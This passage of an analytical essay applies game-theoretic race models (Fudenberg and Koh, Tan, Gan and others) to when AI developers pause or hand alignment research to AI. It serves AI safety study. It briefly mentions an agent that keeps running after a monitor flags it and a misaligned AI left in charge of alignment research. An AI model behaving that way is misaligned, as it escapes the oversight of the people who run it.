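Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, faster detection eliminates the chance of stopping in this example only if p is between about 7 and 12 percent. Two companies that talk to each other and share a fear of catastrophe would probably trust each other more than that. But the range depends heavily on how much the firms gain by stopping. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the discount rate is 30 percent instead of 10, the range is 57 to 70 percent, which is an ordinary level of trust between competitors.

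AI companies have given each other mixed evidence about whether they would pause. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to do so. But that September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. A developer with several rivals also needs every dangerous rival to be willing to pause. If three rivals are each 80 percent likely to pause, and they decide independently, there is only a 51 percent chance that all three will.

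A rival may also be willing to pause but less afraid of a disaster. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a careful state lowers its own safety when it faces such a rival.

### Pauses that firms can reverse

The assumption that stopping is permanent and ends all danger is a strong one. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger remained after firms stopped, only growth in the risk would discourage them from continuing. A high but constant risk would make them race for longer, because they would have less future profit to protect. If firms could start again after stopping, the ceiling would no longer apply, and the threat of resuming could either push the race beyond it or support an earlier stop.

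*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause and restart, with a maximum speed of 1. The safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until the threshold catches up.

Which equilibria exist depends on what a firm gives up by slowing down to speed g. If only one firm slows down, it loses profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both do, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival is also doing less damage to its profits. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, these two amounts separate the three regions. (When it rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

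Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

Pacing means firms wait for safety and each other to catch up, then advance with the threshold. Below 5 percent, a firm would break away even if its rival were pacing, because it values faster growth more than safety. Above 10 percent, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

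In the middle region, both firms do better if they both pace, but neither can get this benefit by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, if the rival always races, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. Two level firms that both pace get 16 percent more than two that race. The results in the table are for firms that respond only to their current positions. If firms can also respond to earlier moves, each can threaten to race forever once the other stops pacing. For hazards up to the upper limit, this threat can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is at least as good for both firms as racing.

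Faster safety progress favors pacing, because pacing then slows the firms less. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits in the table fall from 5 and 10 percent to 1 and 2 percent. More patient firms are also more willing to pace when the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. But racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises slowly enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

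### What rivals cannot see

AI companies usually have stronger systems internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability stays hidden, earns no profit and creates no danger until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it will not close the gap.

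Pacing in the middle region therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. The paper gives an equation for the longest lag that works. With the profit figures above, a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a constant hazard, it gives these results:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |

When pacing is only slightly better than racing, even a small hidden lead is enough to tempt a firm to race. Secrecy matters much less when the hazard is close to 10 percent, because the firm then fears the disaster nearly as much as it wants the lead. At 10 percent or more, firms can keep pacing however long the lag.

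Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an evaluator working inside the company, and mention METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI systems. Such disclosure would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because racing is still an equilibrium at every lag they consider.

### Why the models disagree about information

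Teams in the precipice model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that sees its rival pause can pause too, and a firm considering breaking away knows that its rival will see it and respond. The results are compatible because knowing a rival's position is dangerous when developers can use it only to undercut each other, but they can benefit from seeing its conduct if they can respond in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly write of their own model that information has a different role where states can make agreements and base their choices on each other's behavior.

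The handoff calculation shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose two developers are level, and each has an AI that starts at a 40 percent risk. Checking removes risk at the usual rate of 0.2 a month, enmity is 0.5, and only the first handoff counts. If neither developer can see the other preparing, each would gain by handing off slightly before the other, so both hand off immediately. Each then has an even chance of being first and an expected payoff of 0.45.

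Now suppose a handoff takes several weeks of visible preparation, and a rival that sees it can get ready in time to hand off on the same day. If one developer prepares to hand off in month three, its rival will match it, because matching is worth 0.59 to the rival and letting the first developer win is worth only 0.39. The first developer also gets 0.59, but each would have got 0.72 if both had waited a year. Neither gains by going early, so both can keep checking for as long as it helps.

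A pause before handoff is therefore safer when rivals can see it and respond. A developer considering a pause should ask whether it would notice a rival's preparations in time, and whether the rival knows it would. If the rival thinks it can prepare unseen, it has the same reason to go early as in the first version of the example.

### A secret handoff

A developer that hands off without telling anyone resembles a firm with hidden capabilities. Its rivals go on checking their AI, and by the time they learn of the handoff, the developer may have a lead they cannot close. The comparison with Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates this danger. In their model, a hidden racer has the same top speed as its rival, but a handoff could raise the developer's top speed, as in the ten-step research cycle where automating the last human step doubled the speed. The longest tolerable lag would then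 be shorter than in the table.

If the first handoff settles the race, a rival that learns of it even a day later has already lost. Monitoring is therefore of little use unless it detects preparations for the handoff.

Preparations for a handoff may be hard to see. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has and test the systems it releases, but they cannot easily tell whether people inside the company still check what the AI does. Handoffs can also happen gradually, or by accident when an agent keeps running after a monitor has flagged it. A developer might sincerely deny a handoff even though most of its research decisions no longer involved a person. An evaluator would need a definition that both sides accept, such as the share of research decisions that a person approves before they take effect.

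An evaluator could report this share without revealing how capable the company's AI is. That might be valuable late in a close race, because Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that two developers would then cut safety if they learned they were level. The evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh propose would reveal capability, because in their model capability determines whether a firm has passed the safety threshold. Whether developers should also reveal their capabilities probably depends on whether they can respond to each other. If they can, the information helps each of them notice when the other breaks away; otherwise, they mostly learn how little safety they would have to cut to win.

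The dates in Fudenberg and Koh's models do not carry over to handoff. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that stop have escaped the danger, but two developers that postpone their handoffs still face it, because both may eventually hand off and even a long period of checking may leave some risk. The safety threshold is a closer match, since checking an AI also makes a handoff safer over time. But while a firm past the threshold can pause and let safety catch up, a developer that has handed off too early may not be able to, because a misaligned AI would then be in charge of the alignment research needed to catch up.

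## How much the winner takes

A secret handoff is worrying only if coming second is worse than winning. The handoff calculation represents how much worse with one number, the second-place value w, which is 0.3 in most of the examples. People who call AI a winner-takes-all race may have different losses in mind, and a measure that reduces one can leave another unchanged.

### What a developer loses by coming second

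The loss is partly strategic and partly commercial, because the first company to hand off might take most of the market. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the common belief that the most advanced AI will bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for its owner to dominate the rest of the world. A developer may also believe that its rival would do more harm with AI, by using it for worse purposes or checking it less.

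Lost sales, domination and misuse all make a rival's success less welcome, so they belong in the enmity, e. Careless checking instead makes that success less likely. With m_r for the rival's risk at handoff, the second-place value from the precipice model is

w = (1 − e)(1 − m_r)

A developer with an enmity of 0.65 has a w of 0.3 if it expects a careful rival, whose handoff has a 14 percent risk of failing. A developer that would be just as happy for its rival to win also has a w of 0.3 if it thinks the rival's handoff would fail 70 percent of the time. Both should hand off on the same date. But a promise to share profits would let the hostile developer wait longer and wouldn't help the one that fears carelessness. That developer would gain more by giving its rival better tests. Gan similarly separates the contest for first place from two other reasons to race: impatience and the danger to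 others that each lab ignores.

Strategic dominance would push e close to 1, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer would achieve it. AI that could overpower today's systems might not overpower a rival's system that is only slightly behind. A large lead is also hard to keep. Rivals can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model, and in 2025 AI companies' security was far too weak to stop a determined state. A state that expects to be dominated might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Rapid self-improvement could still give one developer a decisive lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controls the AI.

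*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that several developers might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, which would also mean no single winner. But if the final breakthrough decides the winner, the spread of knowledge makes the current lead less secure. For a developer planning a handoff, theft and leaks can therefore lower enmity while raising the rival hazard, H.

### When every developer is equally careful

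Suppose that all developers have the same enmity and hand off at the same risk, m. The second-place value is then (1 − e)(1 − m). The threshold rule for a single rival has the developer hand off when m = (1 − w)H/(H + σ). Substituting for w and collecting the terms with m gives

m = eH / (σ + eH)

With the usual inputs (an initial risk of 40 percent, σ of 0.2 and H of 0.05 a month), enmity strongly affects the date.

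| Enmity, e | Risk at handoff | Wait | Chance that the rival goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.5 months | 16% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 6.4 months | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 14 months | 50% |

At e = 0, the threshold is zero and rivalry gives the developer no reason to hurry.

Enmity (e) and the rival hazard (H) appear in the formula only as a product. Halving a developer's enmity therefore delays its handoff exactly as much as halving the chance that a rival overtakes it. If leaks double H but also halve e, the handoff date does not change.

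The table keeps H fixed at 5 percent a month. That is reasonable if rivals become capable at a steady rate and each then waits equally long, as in the simplest race between researchers. But if one rival already has a capable AI and is only checking it, lower enmity would make that rival wait longer too, so H would fall and both developers could wait longer than the table shows.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow a race

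Tan's argument that a worse catastrophe would not deter two states ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on a comparison of payoffs. Deploying costs I. The AGI works with probability π and brings the winner a prize worth V, and otherwise both states lose D. If second place is worth nothing, each state compares:

- deploying: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

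The catastrophe term cancels, so a state prefers to deploy whenever πV is greater than I.

For example, let π be 50 percent, I be 10, D be 100 and V be 100. Deploying has an expected payoff of −10, compared with −50 for letting the rival deploy, so each state would rather deploy even though it expects a loss. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −60 and −100, and deploying is still better by 40.

With a D of 100, deployment is worth its risks only if the prize is above 120, but the states will deploy for any prize above 20. Tan calls the range in between the *suicide region*. Doubling D widens the region, because the prize needed to justify the risk rises to 220 while the states still deploy for any prize above 20. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

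This result depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the state does not. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does and both states get zero. Waiting now avoids some of the danger, so deploying is better only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

In the example, the state should deploy if q is above 20 percent. That threshold rises to 60 percent if D is 200 and to 92 percent if D is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe does deter a state that has some doubt about its rival. At q = 0, the condition matches the one Tan gives for a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive.

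The handoff calculation gives a similar answer. If a developer values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a catastrophe at −D, then its enmity, e, is 1/(1 + D) on the scale used here, where catastrophe is 0 and the developer's own success is 1. If a catastrophe is no worse than losing, e is 1 and the developer waits 3.5 months. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, e is 0.1 and the developer waits 14 months.

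In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, high danger leads firms to hold back because a firm that pauses can lower the shared risk and its rival can respond. Tan also discusses a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. According to Tan, the models differ because states in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while in Tan's the race is already under way. But a race can be under way for years before a rival is ready to deploy, so this timing matters less than whether one developer's restraint would make a catastrophe less likely.

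### When self-interest favors a pause

Roussel and colleagues study a case between these extremes, in which pausing lowers the risk even if the other state races, but not by much. If both states pause or both race, the one with a capability lead of Δ wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/u))

where u measures how much luck matters. Racing instead of pausing works like an extra 0.15 of capability, but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W is the *winner's advantage*, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing.

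The earlier thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 are for two evenly matched states with u = 0.1 and W = 1. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.6.

A state that pauses while the other races cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent, so the threshold for pausing in that case is much higher. Both thresholds are lower when the winner's advantage is smaller.

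| Winner's advantage, W | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

More luck has a similar effect, because racing then improves a state's chances less. If u is 0.2 and W is 1, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

When one state is ahead, the two states' interests can diverge. With a lead of 0.2 and the original values of u and W, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both choose the same policy. If C is below 1.4, both states race. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because the leader's pausing gives the laggard a chance to catch up. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither has to trust the other, since the leader would pause anyway.

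Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people and governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Tan notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of the danger. Both can be right, because greater fear does not by itself convince a state that its rival would pause.

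Greater fear might even make it harder for a state to pause alone, because in the model a riskier way of racing is also faster. If the risk from racing is 30 percent instead of 15, the threshold for pausing together falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to 21. Similarly, a developer that could skip most of its checks would gain a lot of time, which would make waiting more dangerous for a rival.

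### Sharing the prize

If developers hurry because the winner takes so much, they could agree to take less. Bova and colleagues add a *windfall clause* to the racing-to-the-precipice model. Under such a clause, firms commit in advance to donate a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Let d be how much a firm minds its profits going to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. The winner's success is then worth 1 − τd to it, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. The firms behave as if their enmity were

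e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose e is 0.5, d is 0.2 and the firms pledge half of the windfall. Their effective enmity drops to 0.28. With public information and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half the windfall, because it is much more likely to get a windfall at all.

For this reason, firms often gain by joining. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a capability spread of 2, firms that do not yet know who will lead would pledge the entire windfall if d is no more than about 0.4. With five firms, the formulas give a limit of 0.67. Firms would then accept donations to causes they like less than a rival's victory, because racing without the clause is so dangerous.

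A firm that already knows it is leading may also want to join, unless its lead is large enough for complete safety without a clause. Its best choice is the smallest pledge that makes complete safety possible, which is 65 percent in the example.

Under the equal-care formula, the 50 percent pledge lengthens the wait before handoff from 6.4 to 9.1 months. It would not help a leader with a known lead of three months and the usual 40 percent initial risk. As the earlier example showed, such a leader can wait beyond month three only if enmity is below about 0.23, which would require a pledge of about 59 percent.

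Tan recommends sharing the prize. In the example with a D of 100, the loser would have to receive about 45 percent of the prize for the states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. The worse the catastrophe, the closer this share comes to half. Tan also proposes making each state post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still discourage early deployment.

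A windfall clause is weakest just after someone wins. Bova and colleagues find that firms would have little reason to withdraw from the clause during the race, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. A clause also works less well when developers mainly fear domination, because it shares money but not military power. It suits companies that mostly compete for customers better than it suits rival states.

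### Short races and long ones

How much the winner takes also depends on what developers earn during the race. Han and colleagues found teams racing unsafely to their own detriment in short races, where the final prize is far larger than any income before it. In long races, that income matters more.

In a long race, a team can respond to what its rival does. Suppose two teams share an income of 4 per round, safety costs each of them 1, and nobody detects unsafe work. Each team then earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe, so safety is better for both once the risk from unsafe work exceeds 50 percent. Han and colleagues find that teams that stay safe as long as their rival does can outcompete unsafe teams at any risk above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, teams would therefore stay safe even though both would earn more on average by being unsafe, and Han and colleagues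 suggest encouraging them to take more risks.

There are two reasons to doubt that advice. The formulas behind the 25 percent threshold assume that a conditionally safe team faces no risk of disaster, even when it copies its rival's unsafe behavior. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the range in which teams are too safe would disappear. Han and colleagues also measure social welfare by the teams' own average payoff, which leaves out everyone else a disaster might harm.

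The contrast between short and long races holds up better. In a long race, a team can keep its rival acting safely by threatening to stop acting safely itself, but in a short race the unsafe team has already won by the time its rival responds. A handoff that settles everything at once resembles the end of a short race. Before the handoff, companies that earn a lot from existing products are in something closer to a long race, and they have more to lose from a disaster.

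### If the rival would be worse

A developer that accepts all this may still argue that it should hand off now because its rival would do worse. This is right only if the rival is likely to hand off soon and likely to do it badly. Going first must also stop the rival, and further checking must be worth less than the time it takes.

Even a very bad rival justifies less haste than the argument suggests. With an enmity of 0.5 and an equally careful rival, the developer waits 6.4 months. If the rival's handoff is certain to end in catastrophe, w falls to 0 and the wait falls to 3.5 months. An immediate handoff would be best only if H were above 13 percent a month. At the usual 5 percent, w would have to be −1, meaning that the rival's arrival is as much worse than catastrophe as catastrophe is worse than success.

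The argument for going first is strongest if the first successful AI brings dominance, since the winner could then prevent other handoffs. Otherwise, the rival may still hand off later and add its own risk. A developer that doubts the winner would dominate can expect to gain less by going first and lose less by coming second.

The belief that the rival would be less safe deserves the most suspicion, because it is flattering to hold. Tan calls the extra incentive it creates the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success. The premium grows with D, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe may hurry the most. Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman cannot all be the safest, but Tan notes that each has justified competing at the frontier partly by pointing to the shortcomings of others.

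Suppose two developers are equally careful, with an enmity of 0.5, but each is convinced that the other's handoff would be a catastrophe. Because of this belief, each will hand off at a risk of 20 percent instead of 11, which makes the other's low opinion of it slightly more accurate.

Mistaken optimism is also dangerous because of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If several developers face the same risk but estimate it differently, the one with the lowest estimate tends to hand off first. The first handoff is therefore likely to come from a developer that has underestimated its own risk. Before a developer relies on being safer than its rival, it should be able to name the checks it does that its rival does not, and show someone with no stake in its success that those checks work.

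### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly reply that a rival isn't certain to race regardless of what others do. A country that races may make its opponent believe it must race too. Similarly, a developer that visibly hurries toward a handoff could lead its rival to hurry, which would give the developer a good reason for its own haste. If H doubled from 5 to 10 percent a month as a result, the best wait at an enmity of 0.5 would fall from 6.4 to 3.5 months.

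They also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests are also of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped after a failed one.

They develop their argument through payoffs for two countries, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

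| What the payoffs include | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the top-row payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. With the bottom-row payoffs, each country prefers not to race if the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing stops being the dominant choice once they include doubts about dominance. But even then, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation, which in their view include joint safety research and agreements that both sides can verify and enforce.

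In all four rows, racing is the better response to a rival that is sure to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race against such a rival, because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, enmity in the handoff calculation would be low and the wait would be longer.

They also argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, because their governments had invested relatively little in it and researchers still moved between the two countries. This is less reassuring to a company competing with other companies. It needs to know whether its competitors plan to hand alignment research to AI, and whether they would wait if it waited.

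## Putting numbers into a model of three competing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs that each want to lead the market and would all suffer from a catastrophe that any of them caused. Gan estimates how much faster the labs go than they would under a common rule, and explains why. The labs choose how much computing power to put into research, not when to hand alignment research to AI, but a developer can weigh another month of checking much as it would weigh another month of delay.

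The model covers a takeoff period that starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task.

### How danger builds up

Each lab divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Computing power doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

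dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where K is the lab's computing power, x is the share it puts into capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is when a model of capability F helps with it. By the end, φ is ten times as high as at the start. Progress therefore feeds on itself. At full speed, the first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and the second half takes three.

Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of a catastrophe:

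λ = (h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt) · e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the *state hazard*, the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. The second is the *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model. Slowing down exposes a lab to the state hazard for longer but does not change the step hazard of a given gain in capability. Knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion. A year of safety research using 5 percent of computing power cuts all later hazard by 64 percent.

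Adding up λ over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, Λ, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−Λ). At full speed Λ is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. The model includes no danger after the takeoff ends. Gan justifies this by suggesting that an AI still under control by then could help align its successors, so a safe takeoff amounts to a successful handoff.

### The value of a month

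A lab that cuts its research share reaches each level of capability later, so it has more safety knowledge when it gets there, but it also spends more months at that level. The *value of a month*, v, is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay saves after both effects:

v = (dΛ/dx) / (−dT/dx)

where T is the length of the takeoff. At a research share of 50 percent, v is about 8.3 percent a month. The extra knowledge saves 10.8 percent and the extra exposure costs 2.6. One month's delay at this rate lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. In the main version of the model, v shrinks as labs slow down, because there is less hazard left to remove.

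A lab compares v with what the delay would cost it. If nobody causes a catastrophe, every lab keeps its basic value as a business and one of them also wins a prize, which is worth half of the industry's total value. Lab n wins with probability

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

The race is modeled as a logit contest, in which arriving early helps but does not guarantee victory. The contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 per month. At that value, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

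Now suppose one lab delays by a month and the others do not. Its payoff falls by 0.25 percent because the money comes later and by 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. In return, only its own AI becomes safer, and that AI is the source of a third of the danger. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if v/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or v is at least 8.25 percent. With N labs, a discount rate r and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, this hurdle is

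Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule delays every lab together. No lab's chance of winning changes and all of v counts, so the hurdle is just r, or 0.25 percent.

### A handoff rule

To apply this to handoff, suppose that three level developers each hand off to their own AI and that a failure by any of them is a catastrophe for all. With a residual misalignment risk of m, another month of checking raises a developer's chance of success by a proportion σm/(1 − m). It should keep checking as long as

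σm/(1 − m) > r + κ(N − 1)π/N

The right-hand side is the same 2.75 percent. With the usual initial risk of 40 percent and a safety learning rate of 0.2, the left-hand side starts at 13 percent and falls to 2.75 percent after 6.0 months. The risk is then 12 percent. Under a common rule, the same developers would wait 23 months, until the risk was 0.4 percent.

A developer with a second-place value of 0.3 and a rival hazard of 4.2 percent a month would hand off at the same 12 percent risk. That hazard is close to the 5 percent in the earlier examples, but both figures rest on assumptions, so the agreement means little. A first handoff might also bring a much bigger advantage than an early product. If each month's head start mattered twice as much, the developers would wait only 3.3 months.

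### What makes the labs race

The next table shows what the labs do when one or both of the pressures on them disappear. The 37-month figure comes from putting Gan's research share into the model's formula for takeoff length.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
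| Separate choices, no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If every lab also had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the common rule would lower the probability to 4.1 percent.

Computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, so a research share of 0.06 percent, though close to zero, is by the end larger than the lab's entire supply at the start. The result therefore depends on labs continuing to buy chips at the current pace for almost six years while using nearly all of them to serve customers. The model leaves revenue from those customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it cannot show whether they could afford this.

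How much of the race the contest explains depends on which pressure is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If labs first have to count all the hazard they cause, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap and the shared hazard for 35 percent.

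The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if its private gains from speed were three times as large. Tripling raises those gains from 2.75 to 8.25 percent a month with the contest, but only from 0.25 to 0.75 percent without it. Two people can therefore both be right about the same race when one attributes most of the danger to competition for the market and the other attributes it to labs not fully counting harm to others. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

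### More labs, one careful lab, and open research

With two labs, the model gives a research share of 11 percent and a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. With four, labs put everything except their safety share into research, and the probability is 81 percent. These results assume that the labs divide a fixed amount of danger, so each lab takes a smaller part of it into account as their number grows. Gan also tries a version in which each new lab adds its own danger. Research shares can then fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five labs.

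The handoff rule resembles the second version, since each developer has its own AI. With the prize held at the same size, the wait is 6.4 months with two developers, 6.0 with three and 6.1 with four, so Gan's finding that more labs race harder does not hold for handoff dates under these assumptions. The danger still grows with more developers because more handoffs have to succeed, and the chance that all of them do falls from 79 percent with two developers to 61 percent with four.

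One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the business, a slight slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up instead.

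Both pressures also disappear if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab is fully exposed to the danger its research adds to, so the labs choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. For handoff, the labs would also have to keep publishing after AI took over the research, when one of them could gain the most by stopping.

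### Where the inputs come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent for the racing labs are inputs to the model, not results. They come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, as do the three companies and the 40 percent risk used to fit the productivity of safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* introduces its figures "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

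Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and picks the κ that makes this their best choice, rather than estimating κ from data on how much a head start is worth. Impatience and the shared hazard together justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so Gan attributes the rest of the hurdle to the contest. If labs race partly for another reason, such as a belief that their rivals are less careful, this method wrongly includes that effect in κ.

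No value of κ fits if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because labs would then exceed the 50 percent research share even if speed brought no prize. The survey medians mentioned earlier are below that limit, but they cover AI in general rather than a takeoff at full speed. The fit also fails if more than about 79 percent of the danger is state hazard, or if strict assessments leave a risk above about 49 percent.

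The most pressing failure occurs when takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, exposure cancels 6.4 percentage points of a month's value instead of 2.6. A lab whose rivals stayed at 50 percent would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as hard as it could. If κ stays at 0.075 instead, all the labs choose to race as hard as they can, finishing in seven months with a 77 percent probability of catastrophe.

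Such takeoffs are well within current forecasts. Gan notes that the median takeoff lengths in the AI Futures Project's published model run from 9 to 18 months. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone on the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the group's median date for top-expert-dominating AI as July 2027. A takeoff ending then would last less than 13 months, unless the Automated Coder had already arrived by June 2026. ronbodkin's own model gives February 2029 because it assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging whether research has real value.

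### One lab with a year to spare

Two companion papers replace the rivals with a deadline that allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late. The three racing labs still have a 47 percent probability of catastrophe under the best common rule that meets this deadline. Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a lab could use the same year of delay much better.

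Under this plan, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, even if the productivity of safety research is only 69 percent of the fitted value. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years.

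The plan also keeps the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip on safety research, and all of them together take 17 months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

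A lab can also add safety research without losing any time if it takes the computing power from customers instead of from capability research. In the model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, if customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk is lower. A developer close to handoff could likewise raise σ by giving its testers more chips, without letting rivals catch up. The lost revenue might leave it with fewer chips later, which Gan does not model.

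### The White House Accord

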